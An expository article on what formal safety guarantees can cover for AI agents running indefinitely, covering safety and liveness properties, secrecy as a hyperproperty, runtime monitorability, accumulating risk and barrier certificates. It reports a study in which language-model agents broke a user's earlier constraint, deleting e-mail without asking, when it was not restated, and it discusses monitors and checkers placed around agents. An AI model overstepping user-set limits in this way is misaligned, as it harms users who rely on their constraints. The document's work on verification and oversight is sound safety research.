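# What kinds of safety guarantees are possible over unbounded deployment horizons

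## What does it mean to guarantee safety for an unlimited time?

A safety guarantee is a statement that a system will not do certain harmful things, together with an argument that other people can check. Engineers usually give one as a rate or for a fixed period. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Since the 1970s, computer science researchers have given a stronger kind of guarantee by proving that some programs never reach a bad state, however long they run. This is harder for AI systems because they may run for years in many copies while they learn, or while their owners replace them with new versions. A guarantee's deployment horizon is the period it covers, and the horizon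 is unbounded when the guarantee has no end date.

Consider a company that leaves its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent reads offers, negotiates and places orders, and the company retrains it from time to time. The company makes four demands:

- The agent never exceeds its spending limit.
- It eventually answers every supplier.
- Its purchases never reveal a secret bid, such as the price the company means to offer in a sealed tender.
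- It never acts against the company's interests.

These four guarantees have little in common mathematically, so what we can prove about each one differs, even though they would look like the same type of clause in a contract.

### Traces, properties and what a proof rests on

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) introduced the standard vocabulary. It models one run of a program as a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states, each reached in a single step from the one before. A run that stops also counts as infinite because its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set. The property "never exceeds the limit" contains exactly the traces in which total spending stays within the limit in every state. This definition sets no end date, so a proof that the agent has the property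 covers all future time.

The spending limit is a safety property because any violation happens at some finite point and nothing later can undo it. The duty to answer suppliers is a liveness property. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the answer may still come.

A specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 2000) defines its meaning as a property, which is the set of behaviours that represent correct execution. The secret bid does not fit this definition well, because whether a series of steel orders reveals the bid depends on what the agent would have ordered had the bid been different, and a single trace does not contain that information. The relevant notion is opacity, which *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines using an observer who sees only some of the events. The system is opaque if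 this observer can never know that the secret event has happened, because some other possible run looks the same and lacks the event.

The company's interests are an even worse case, because nobody has a formal statement of them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar demand, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A proof about "the company's interests" applies only to the formula used to represent them.

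Most demands also concern the agent's environment, so a proof relies on a world model, which is a mathematical description of that environment. Here it might cover how the bank books payments, whether invoices arrive late, and whether a supplier can change a price after the order. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier shows only that the system meets its specification relative to the world model. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For markets and people, they may have to learn the model from data, and then someone has to establish that it is good enough. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that an agent refines as it operates and that can still be formally analyzed. It points to working components but presents the combined approach as a vision.

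Nobody can inspect infinitely many traces of infinite length, so a proof needs a certificate, which is a finite object that a person or program can check and that implies a property of every run. Suppose the payment service rejects any order that would take total spending over the limit. Spending starts below the limit and no single step can take it over, so it never exceeds the limit. The same approach works for some random systems. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) explains that a suitable function of the state, whose expected value falls at each step, reduces a question about whole runs to a condition on individual steps. The condition may fail in the system's real environment, so the paper proposes continuing to test it during operation.

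The guarantee still depends on the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for it to hold. For the payment check, these include the code that adds up the orders and the database that stores the total. There must also be no way to pay that bypasses the check.

The trusted base is easy to underestimate. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents whose user had stated a safety constraint many turns earlier, such as asking before deleting any e-mail. They compared runs in which the user restated the constraint with matched runs in which it appeared only in the earlier conversation. In 11.5% of the matched pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the reminder and broke the constraint without it, even though nobody was attacking the agent. Shen and colleagues propose placing a deterministic rule checker between the agent and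 the outside world, and with it they saw no such failures in their GPT-5.5 experiments. But their formal guarantee assumes that the whole pipeline works, and the pipeline begins with a language model that extracts the constraints from the conversation and decides which of them apply to the new task. If that model misses a spending limit, the checker cannot enforce it, so the trusted base includes the language model, however simple the checker is.

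Every guarantee therefore has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a tutorial for a specification language, points out that the language allows any system to crash at the worst possible moment unless the specification rules this out. A crashed agent never exceeds its limit, but it also answers no one, so proving that it answers suppliers requires assuming that it does not stop forever. van Glabbeek and Hofner (2019) call a result of this sort a conditional guarantee, meaning that "all bets are off" when the assumption fails.

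### Five strengths of guarantee

"The agent will not exceed its limit" can mean at least five things once chance enters the world model.

1. On every run: no trace that the model allows breaks the limit.
2. With probability one: traces that break the limit may exist, but together they have probability zero.
3. With probability at least 1−ε for ever: the chance that the agent exceeds the limit at any time in its endless run is at most ε, say 1%.
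4. As a long-run average: the share of orders that exceed the limit settles at or below some figure, say one in 10,000.
5. As a failure rate per hour: in any given hour the chance of a violation is at most some small number.

A guarantee that holds on every run also holds with probability one, but the converse is false. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) gives the example of a network that loses each message with a fixed probability $p$. A sender who keeps resending will get through with probability one, because the chance of $k$ losses in a row is $p^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Yet it remains possible for the network to lose every message. The difference between the two guarantees matters for the duty to answer suppliers. It usually doesn't matter for the spending limit, because a violation happens after finitely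 many steps, and if each of those steps has a positive probability, so does the whole sequence.

A guarantee of safety with probability 1−ε for ever is stronger than it may look, because ε limits the total chance of failure over the entire future, not the chance on each day. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) certifies such a guarantee by combining a bound on the chance of ever leaving a region of states with a proof that runs that stay inside the region meet the specification with probability one.

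A guarantee about the long-run average is much weaker. It allows any finite number of violations, and even infinitely many if they become rare enough. For example, an agent that overspends on orders 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has overspent on about $\sqrt{N}$ of its first $N$ orders, a share that goes to zero as $N$ grows. This standard is sensible for late replies or small overcharges, where good months make up for bad ones, but it doesn't rule out an order that would bankrupt the company.

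Dalrymple and colleagues use "quantitative safety guarantee" for several of these, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which one is meant. It can be a proof that the system always meets its specification, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

### How small risks accumulate

Most safety figures are failure rates, and a constant failure rate gives less assurance the longer a system runs. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure each day, independent of other days. The chance of no failure in $n$ days is $(1-0.00001)^n$, which is about 96% over ten years and under 3% over 1,000 years.

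A thousand years of operation is relevant even to a software product, because exposure adds up across copies as well as over time. A company running 10,000 copies accumulates a thousand years of operation in about five weeks. Over ten years, those copies would have about 365 failures on average, and the chance of having none is below $10^{-150}$.

This assumes that copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If all 10,000 always failed together, the chance of a failure-free decade would again be 96%, but any failure would affect every copy. Real fleets presumably fall in between.

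*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI policy, assigning a monthly hazard rate to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A rate of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of losing control within the year is $1-e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%.

If the risk never falls below some fixed positive level, survival for ever has probability zero. To do better the risk has to shrink, and it has to shrink fast enough. Let $p_n$ be the risk at step $n$, with the steps independent and no $p_n$ equal to 1. Then

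$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p_n < \infty .$$

Since $1-p \le e^{-p}$, the chance of surviving the first $N$ steps is at most $e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_N)}$. If the sum of the risks grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, and so does the chance of survival. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving everything after that step is more than one half. Each of the finitely many earlier steps also leaves a positive chance of survival, so the product is positive.

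Suppose each step is one retraining of the purchasing agent, and the $n$th retraining has a $0.01/n^2$ risk of introducing a serious fault. The risk is 1% for the first retraining, 0.01% for the tenth, and one in a million for the hundredth. The risks add up to about 1.64%, and the chance that no retraining ever introduces the fault is about 98.4%. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) imposes the finite-sum condition on approval gates, the procedures that accept or reject each proposed change to a system, because the condition leaves a positive probability that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.

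Risks that merely fall towards zero are not enough. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first $n$ of them is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero. (That work assigns survival for ever an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every ordinary positive number.)

Shen and colleagues prove that failure is certain, even if the steps are not independent, whenever the chance of failing at each step, given any failure-free history, stays above the corresponding term of a sequence with an infinite sum. If that chance is always at least $\epsilon$, the probability of a failure within $n$ steps is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an agent that had an 11.5% chance of overlooking a constraint on each relevant occasion, this lower bound is 91% after twenty occasions.

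Risk can shrink over time if redundancy keeps growing, as in the data backup example in *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008). Each hard drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner restores the failed drives and adds one more drive every year. The data then have about a 29% chance of surviving forever, because they are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. But if there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys every drive together, the probability of surviving forever falls to zero. For the purchasing agent, adding copies raises the risk, since one bad copy is enough to break the spending limit. The warning about a constant common cause still applies, for example to a flaw that each new version inherits.

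### Why reason about endless runs

Infinite sums matter even though no purchasing agent will run forever, partly because any particular end date is arbitrary. Scrivens observes that a self-improving system has no natural stopping point and that its owner can exceed any fixed number of modifications by extending the deployment. A company that obtains a ten-year guarantee and then renews the contract needs a new argument to cover the extension.

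The more useful reason to consider an unbounded horizon is that it separates guarantees that weaken with time, copies or versions from those that don't. The argument about the payment service is as strong on day one million as on day one, and retraining the agent doesn't affect it, provided the retrained agent cannot bypass the service. If each of 10,000 copies has its own $1,000 limit, however, the fleet can spend $10 million without breaking any individual guarantee, so the check has to apply to the shared total. By contrast, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per day is not reassuring for a large enough fleet.

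Treating time as unlimited can make a safety standard too lenient or too strict. A requirement that an agent "eventually" answer a supplier is met even if the answer takes a century. On the other hand, if the $n$th retraining carries a fault risk of $0.01/n$ instead of $0.01/n^2$, the risks sum to infinity and a fault is certain in the end. Yet the chance of having avoided one is still about 87% after a million retrainings, and it falls to a half only after something like $10^{30}$. When the probability of avoiding a fault tends to zero, it is therefore worth working out how fast it falls before rejecting the system.

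A guarantee can also weaken over time because of its assumptions. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof covers $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The lower bound on confidence that the real system meets its specification is then only $(1-\epsilon)^n$, even though the proof itself allows no exceptions. With one step a day and an $\epsilon$ of 1 in 100,000, that bound is 96% after ten years and under 3% after a thousand. An agent with no proof and a daily failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have the same figures.

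## Which properties can be proved or refuted over an endless run?

A single overspend in the payment log proves that the purchasing agent has broken its spending limit. But an agent that hasn't answered a supplier could still do so later, so no log, however long, can prove that it never will.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, drew this distinction between safety and liveness for programs in which several processes run at once. In Lamport's example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. "The producer never adds a message to a full buffer" is a safety property, and it holds even if the computer never runs the consumer. Proving a liveness property, such as "the consumer eventually takes out every message", requires assuming that such runs don't occur.

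### Every property combines safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. Write $\sigma$ for a trace, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states, and $\sigma_i\beta$ for those states followed by an endless continuation $\beta$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\text{for every trace } \sigma\notin P \text{ there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\beta\notin P \text{ for all } \beta,$$

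and $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\text{for every finite sequence of states } \alpha \text{ there is a } \beta \text{ such that } \alpha\beta\in P .$$

A violation of a safety property therefore occurs at a specific time, but a liveness property can hold over an endless run without being fulfilled by any specific time. For example, an agent never finishes complying with the liveness property "the agent files reports infinitely often".

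Many demands are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Suppose the company requires that the agent place no order until the finance department approves its budget, and that the approval does come. If the agent orders early, a finite record is enough to show the violation. The demand is also violated if the department never approves the budget, but no finite record can show that. The demand is the intersection of a safety property (no order comes before approval) and a liveness property (approval eventually comes).

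Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\overline{P}$ be the set of traces whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in $P$. This set contains $P$, and it is a safety property because any trace outside it has a beginning with no continuation in $P$, so every trace with that beginning is also outside $\overline{P}$. Let $L$ consist of $P$ and all traces outside $\overline{P}$. It is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in $L$. If the sequence has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is in $L$. If it has none, all its continuations are outside $\overline{P}$ and so in $L$. A trace in both $\overline{P}$ and $L$ must be in $P$, so $P=\overline{P}\cap L$.

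*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) gives the example of a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one at a time and eventually stops. Any finite stretch of counting could still end in a stop, so the safety part, $\overline{P}$, also allows the counter to go on for ever, and only the liveness part rules that out. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) showed how to construct the two parts mechanically for properties that a certain kind of finite-state machine can describe. The split is useful because proving safety requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a quantity that cannot keep falling for ever.

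How a contract divides a demand into clauses also matters. Alpern and Schneider proved that any property of a system with at least two states is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For the spending limit, these could be:

- The agent stays within its limit or eventually stops buying for good.
- The agent stays within its limit or keeps buying for ever.

An agent that has overspent can still satisfy either clause but not both, so together the clauses are equivalent to the spending limit. However, an auditor who checks each clause separately will never find a violation.

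### Writing demands in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard notation for properties of traces. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. $\Box\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later point, and $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually") means that it holds now or at some later point. $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every point before it. Some demands on the purchasing agent then look like this:

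- $\Box\,\textit{within}$: total spending is always within the limit.
- $\neg\textit{order}\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{approval}$: approval comes, and no order comes before it.
- $\Box\Diamond\,\textit{report}$: the agent files reports infinitely often, since at every point another report lies ahead.
- $\Box(\textit{request}\Rightarrow\Diamond\,\textit{answer})$: after every request there is eventually an answer.

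Small changes to a formula can greatly change what it requires. $\Diamond\Box\,\textit{report}$ means that from some point on the agent does nothing but file reports, so an agent that reports every Friday satisfies $\Box\Diamond\,\textit{report}$ but violates $\Diamond\Box\,\textit{report}$. A single answer satisfies the last formula in the list for all earlier requests, whoever made them, so the company needs a separate formula for each supplier, or for each request if a supplier can have several open at once.

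### What a finite observation can settle

A runtime monitor has observed only a finite prefix of the trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore defined three verdicts for an LTL formula: "true" if every continuation of the prefix satisfies it, "false" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. The table assumes that the monitor has no information about the system and must treat every continuation as possible.

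| Demand | If it holds, will some finite prefix show it? | If it fails, will some finite prefix show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending is always within the limit | No | Yes |
| The agent eventually files a report | Yes | No |
| No order until approval, and approval comes | Yes | Only if an order comes too early |
| The agent files reports infinitely often | No | No |
| The agent answers every request | No | No |

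*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives an argument for the last row. Whatever has happened so far, the run could continue with nothing but unanswered requests, which violates the demand, or with nothing but answers, which satisfies it. Even ten years of prompt service or ten years of silence would therefore neither prove nor refute that the run meets the demand.

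A monitor with a model of the system can reach verdicts that observation alone could never establish, though they are only as reliable as the model. Bollig describes a system that runs quietly for some time, produces either a reset or an error, and then stays quiet forever. An observer who knows this and sees a reset can conclude that no error will ever occur. Similarly, if the company knows that a closed account can never reopen, it can conclude when the account closes that an agent still within its limit will stay there.

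Bauer and co-authors also proposed letting the monitor give provisional verdicts and change them later, but such a verdict can depend on little more than when someone checks it. Amjad and colleagues consider a light that alternates between on and off and is required to be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict is "true" if the light was on at the last observation and "false" if it was off, even though the light works correctly the whole time.

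### Degrees of monitorability

Roughly, a property is monitorable if monitoring it can be of some use, though researchers disagree about how much use. Pnueli and Zaks call a property monitorable after a finite prefix (the part of the run seen so far) if some finite continuation would settle it as true or false. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that a property could then count as monitorable overall if it is monitorable after at least one prefix, or only if it is monitorable after every prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart require every prefix. They call a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation would settle the property, so a property is monitorable in their sense if it has no ugly prefixes.

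Amjad and colleagues arranged these definitions in a hierarchy and checked their proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They use the term guarantee property for one that, like "eventually files a report", always shows in a finite prefix when it holds. From the strictest class to the loosest, with each contained in the next:

1. Strongly monitorable properties, for which every run reaches a verdict. These are exactly the properties that are both safety and guarantee properties, such as "the agent files a report within its first ten steps".
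2. Safety properties and guarantee properties, for which the monitor detects every violation or every fulfilment, but not necessarily both.
3. Obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee properties using "and" and "or". An example is "the agent never overspends and eventually files a report".
4. Properties without ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible.
5. Weakly monitorable properties, for which at least one prefix gives a verdict. Consider "the agent's first order goes to an approved supplier, or it files reports infinitely often". An approved first order settles this at once, but after any other first order no verdict can ever come.

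"The agent answers every request" isn't even weakly monitorable. But it is easy to turn it into a property that Bauer and co-authors would accept. "The agent answers every request, or the company at some point closes its account" has no ugly prefixes, because closing the account would settle it at any time. As long as the account stays open, though, a monitor learns nothing about whether the agent will answer its suppliers. A contract that merely requires a property to be "monitorable" may therefore buy very little, and it should name the verdicts that the monitor must be able to reach. (Even a monitor that detects every overspend may report it only after the money has gone. Preventing it takes enforcement, which has limits of its own.)

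The unlimited horizon itself creates difficulty here. For each number $i$, a monitor can confirm that the agent has filed at least $i$ reports. Filing reports "infinitely often" means doing this for every $i$, which a monitor can neither confirm nor refute.

The strongest class also depends on an unstated assumption that every run continues forever. Aceto and colleagues allow runs that stop, and in that setting only trivial properties have a monitor that reaches the right verdict on every run. This is because a run might stop before its first step, so the monitor would need a verdict on the empty run. Since verdicts are final, it would have to give the same verdict on every longer run.

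### What a deadline gains and loses

The obvious repair for the duty to answer suppliers is a deadline. "The agent answers every request within ten days" becomes false as soon as one request has waited longer than that. If each step of the trace is one day and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step", the formula is

$$\Box\bigl(\textit{request}\Rightarrow \textit{answer}\lor\bigcirc\textit{answer}\lor\dots\lor\bigcirc^{10}\textit{answer}\bigr).$$

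Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a set time has many characteristics of a safety property, whereas a response "eventually" is a classic liveness property. He therefore defined safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. If the monitor measures time by counting the agent's own actions instead of days, an agent that freezes never misses a deadline, so the clock has to run independently of the agent and becomes part of the trusted base.

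A deadline also rules out some systems that meet the original requirement. In one of Bollig's examples, an error always becomes visible to the observer eventually, but for any fixed delay, there is a run in which it takes longer. Similarly, in the lossy network from the previous section, every message that the sender keeps resending gets through with probability one, but over an endless series of independent messages, some message is certain to need more than $k$ attempts, however large $k$ is.

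According to Lamport, it is also harder to prove that a program will finish within a given time than to prove that it will finish eventually. He considers the easier proof still useful, because understanding why a program finishes helps one judge whether it will finish soon enough. He also recommends checking liveness to find mistakes, because a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

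Finally, a late answer violates a deadline just as much as no answer does. Once the agent misses the ten-day deadline, it has permanently violated the safety property, even if it answers on day eleven. A company that still wants an answer after the deadline should keep the "eventually" clause alongside it.

### Why secrecy needs more than one run

Keeping the bid secret requires a different kind of specification, because no single trace is enough to determine whether the agent's purchases reveal it. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) develops a theory of such requirements. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems rather than acceptable traces, where each system is represented by the set of all traces it can produce.

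Observational determinism, a strict form of secrecy, requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider keep looking the same. Two finite logs can refute it. The company could run two copies of the agent with different secret bids but identical supplier offers. If the copies place different orders, secrecy has failed. A monitor watching only one copy could not detect this failure.

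Observational determinism also forbids harmless random variation, so other definitions are more permissive. Opacity, for example, requires only that each run with the secret event have a matching run without it. But collecting logs can't refute opacity, because the system may be able to produce a matching run that it hasn't produced yet.

It can also break when the system changes. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit does nothing that the first one couldn't do, but it gives the secret away. Removing possible behaviours can never break a property of single traces, so if the purchasing agent keeps to its spending limit, a new version that only removes some of its possible behaviours will too, but the new version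 may start leaking the bid. Observational determinism doesn't have this weakness, since a condition on every pair of runs still holds when there are fewer runs.

Some ordinary service targets are hyperproperties too. One example is requiring the mean response time over all runs to be under one second, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Requiring the mean within each run to be under one second is a property of traces.

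Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty. They did not claim that all such policies are, because the term "information-flow policy" has no universally accepted formal definition. So a company that wants its bid kept secret has to choose which kind of secrecy it means.

### The demand that fits no class

The spending limit is a safety property, the duty to answer suppliers is a liveness property, and the secrecy of the bid is a hyperproperty. "The agent never acts against the company's interests" belongs to no class until someone decides which runs, or which systems, are acceptable. The candidates differ in kind:

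- The agent never makes a purchase that the board has vetoed. This is a safety property.
- Every purchase eventually pays for itself. This is a liveness property, provided that any purchase might still pay off later.
- Averaged over all possible runs, the agent costs less than the staff it replaced. This is a hyperproperty.

These three demands are different. An agent that buys nothing satisfies the first two but may ruin the company, while one that defies a veto may save a lot of money. Shareholders, managers and next year's board could each prefer a different formula. A more expressive logic would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the company wants.

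Alpern and Schneider faced a mild form of this problem with their own definitions. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety or liveness is correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts, so they argued from examples and invited critics to produce a property that the definition misclassified. The company can likewise test a formula for its interests against cases on which everyone agrees. These tests may expose a bad formula, but they cannot prove that a formula is right for cases nobody has thought of, some of which an agent will meet if it runs for years.

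## How can a finite proof cover an endless run?

A proof that the purchasing agent never breaks its spending limit has to cover steps that haven't happened yet. The argument about the payment service covered future steps by induction over time. We check that the system starts in an acceptable state and that no single step leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one.

The acceptable states form an inductive invariant. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give the standard definition, which amounts to three conditions on a set $I$ of states:

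- Every initial state is in $I$.
- If a state is in $I$, so is every state that the system can reach from it in one step.
- No unsafe state is in $I$.

Suppose some run reached an unsafe state. It started inside $I$ and ended outside, so some step took it out of $I$, which contradicts the second condition.

### True properties that are not inductive

A counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step never equals 7, but the proof fails if we let $I$ be all whole numbers other than 7. That set contains 5, and one step from 5 leads to 7. The counter never reaches 5, but the condition on steps covers every number in $I$.

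Adding "the counter is even" repairs the proof. Zero is even, an even number plus 2 is even, and 7 is odd. This is called strengthening. We prove more than we need because the stronger statement carries over from each step to the next.

Suppose the service approves orders first and pays for them later, with a limit of $1,000 on total payments. "Payments so far are within the limit" is not inductive, because it allows a state with $900 paid and $300 approved but unpaid, where paying the $300 would break the limit. "Payments so far plus approved but unpaid orders are within the limit" is inductive if the service approves an order only when the new total stays within the limit. Paying for an approved order then leaves the total unchanged.

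A failed induction is not evidence that a system is unsafe. Every safe system has an inductive invariant, the set of all states it can reach, but that set may be too complicated to describe or check.

Another repair is k-induction, which keeps the property but assumes that it held for the last $k$ states instead of one. For a counter that cannot go below zero, $k=4$ is enough. The first four values, 0, 2, 4 and 6, all differ from 7. Whenever four consecutive values differ from 7, the next one does too, because it could equal 7 only if the four had begun at −1.

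### An example with bounded disturbances

Induction also works when the state is a real number and the environment interferes. Suppose the agent manages a store of steel, and let $x_t$ be the difference in tonnes between the stock and its target in week $t$. The agent's orders close half the gap each week, while unexpected demand and faulty deliveries shift the stock by some amount $d_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+d_t,\qquad -1\le d_t\le 1 .$$

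The company wants the difference to stay between −3 and 3, and it starts between −2 and 2. If $|x_t|\le 2$, then

$$|x_{t+1}|\le 0.5\cdot 2+1=2 ,$$

so the range from −2 to 2 is an inductive invariant, and it lies inside the safe range. This one line covers every possible sequence of disturbances, including one that an opponent picks to cause the most trouble.

More generally, the range from $-r$ to $r$ is invariant exactly when $0.5r+1\le r$, which means $r\ge 2$. So the safe range is also invariant, and the company could start anywhere in it.

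The bound on $d_t$ is essential. If the disturbances were Gaussian, and so unbounded, the stock would eventually leave any bounded range with probability one, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*.

### Barrier certificates

A drone or a power grid moves continuously, so there is no "next step" to check. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, replaced the set $I$ with a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot x=f(x,d)$, where $d$ is a disturbance from a known set $D$. In its now usual form, a barrier certificate satisfies

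$$\begin{aligned}
B(x)&>0 &&\text{for every unsafe } x,\\
B(x)&\le 0 &&\text{for every initial } x,\\
\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}(x)\,f(x,d)&<0 &&\text{whenever } B(x)=0 \text{ and } d\in D .
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the last line is the rate at which $B$ changes along a run. A run starts where $B$ is zero or negative. It could reach an unsafe state only if $B$ rose through zero, but $B$ is falling wherever $B=0$, so we can prove that the run stays safe without calculating its path.

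The original theorem had "$\le 0$" in the last line, which is slightly too weak. If $\dot x=1$ and $B(x)=x^3$, the rate of change of $B$ at $x=0$ is zero, so the condition holds, yet a run that starts at −1 passes through 0 and reaches 1. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict inequality. Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a more demanding version in which $B$ never rises anywhere, which is sound.

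For the steel store, $B(x)=|x|-2$ serves the same purpose. But this system moves in weekly jumps that could skip over the boundary, so we have to check every state with $B\le 0$, not only those on the boundary.

When the equations are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial $B$ by trying to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that, for polynomials of fixed degree, the computation this search requires grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Most neural networks are not polynomials, so researchers have had to find certificates for them in other ways.

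### Proving that something eventually happens

In Alpern and Schneider's scheme, proving that the agent answers its suppliers requires both an invariant and a ranking function, a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

Suppose the agent answers the oldest open request every day. For any given request, the number of open requests ahead of it is a whole number that falls by one each day and cannot go below zero, so the agent eventually reaches it. The argument relies on the invariant that new requests join the back of the queue. If urgent requests can jump ahead, the number can rise and a supplier may wait forever.

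If the quantity is a real number, it has to fall by at least some fixed amount each time. Suppose the steel store starts 3 tonnes over its target and the disturbance is always 1. The excess then goes 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, falling every week without ever reaching 2. We can prove, however, that the stock eventually comes within 2.5 tonnes of the target, because outside that range the gap shrinks by more than 0.25 tonnes a week. Starting from a gap of 10 tonnes, this takes at most 30 weeks. (That bound is crude, and the true worst case is four weeks.)

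Control engineers use a related tool called a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. Finding one proves that the system settles at the target.

### Letting one neural network propose and a solver check

When a neural network controls a system, it is rarely possible to guess a certificate by hand. Researchers therefore train another network to serve as the certificate, in a loop:

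1. They train the certificate network until it satisfies the conditions at a sample of states.
2. A solver searches the whole region for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If the solver finds one, it joins the training data and training resumes. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but reports that the combination works on many kinds of problem. The loop can also train the controller. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), fast searches add likely counterexamples to those from the solver, and if the final check fails, both the controller and its certificate go back to training.

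Poor training can waste time here, but it can't produce a false proof, because the trusted base includes the solver and not the training process.

Many recent solvers work by bounding and splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the controller, the dynamics and the certificate into one function, and the task is to show that this function is positive throughout a region. A toy case is to show that $x^2-x+1$ is positive for $x$ between 0 and 1. Since $x^2\ge 0$ and $-x\ge -1$, the expression is at least 0, but the proof needs a bound above 0. After splitting the range at 0.5, the same reasoning gives at least 0.5 on the left half and at least 0.25 on the right, which completes the proof. The real verifier uses tighter bounds and processes tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics card. It can also run out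 of time and return "unknown".

Checking a certificate often takes far longer than finding one. Oumer and colleagues mention a case where finding certificates took about two minutes, but the solver timed out after six hours without verifying them.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues built the check into the training. Their error measure covers whole sets of states instead of samples, so once the error reaches zero, the certificate is proved. The method succeeded in every run on 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. On an eight-variable benchmark, it averaged one second, while FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, averaged 48 seconds and succeeded in 80% of its runs.

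### How large a system can we certify?

The main obstacle is the number of regions. If a proof divides each axis into ten pieces, two state variables give 100 regions, six give a million, and ten give ten billion. Solvers avoid many of these regions by splitting only where they have to, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still concludes that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually become intractable.

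Most certified systems are therefore small. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) includes a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables, and its controller has two layers of eight neurons each. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained and verified a controller for a ten-variable drone in under ten minutes. Their method checks $2^n$ corners for $n$ variables, which is 1,024 for this drone but about a billion for a system with 30 variables.

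The size of the network also affects verification time, but larger networks don't always take longer. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified a certificate network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds. A smaller one, with two layers of 64, needed three million regions and 36 minutes. An older type of solver took over ten minutes on a problem that their method finished in under two seconds, and the older solver timed out on harder problems.

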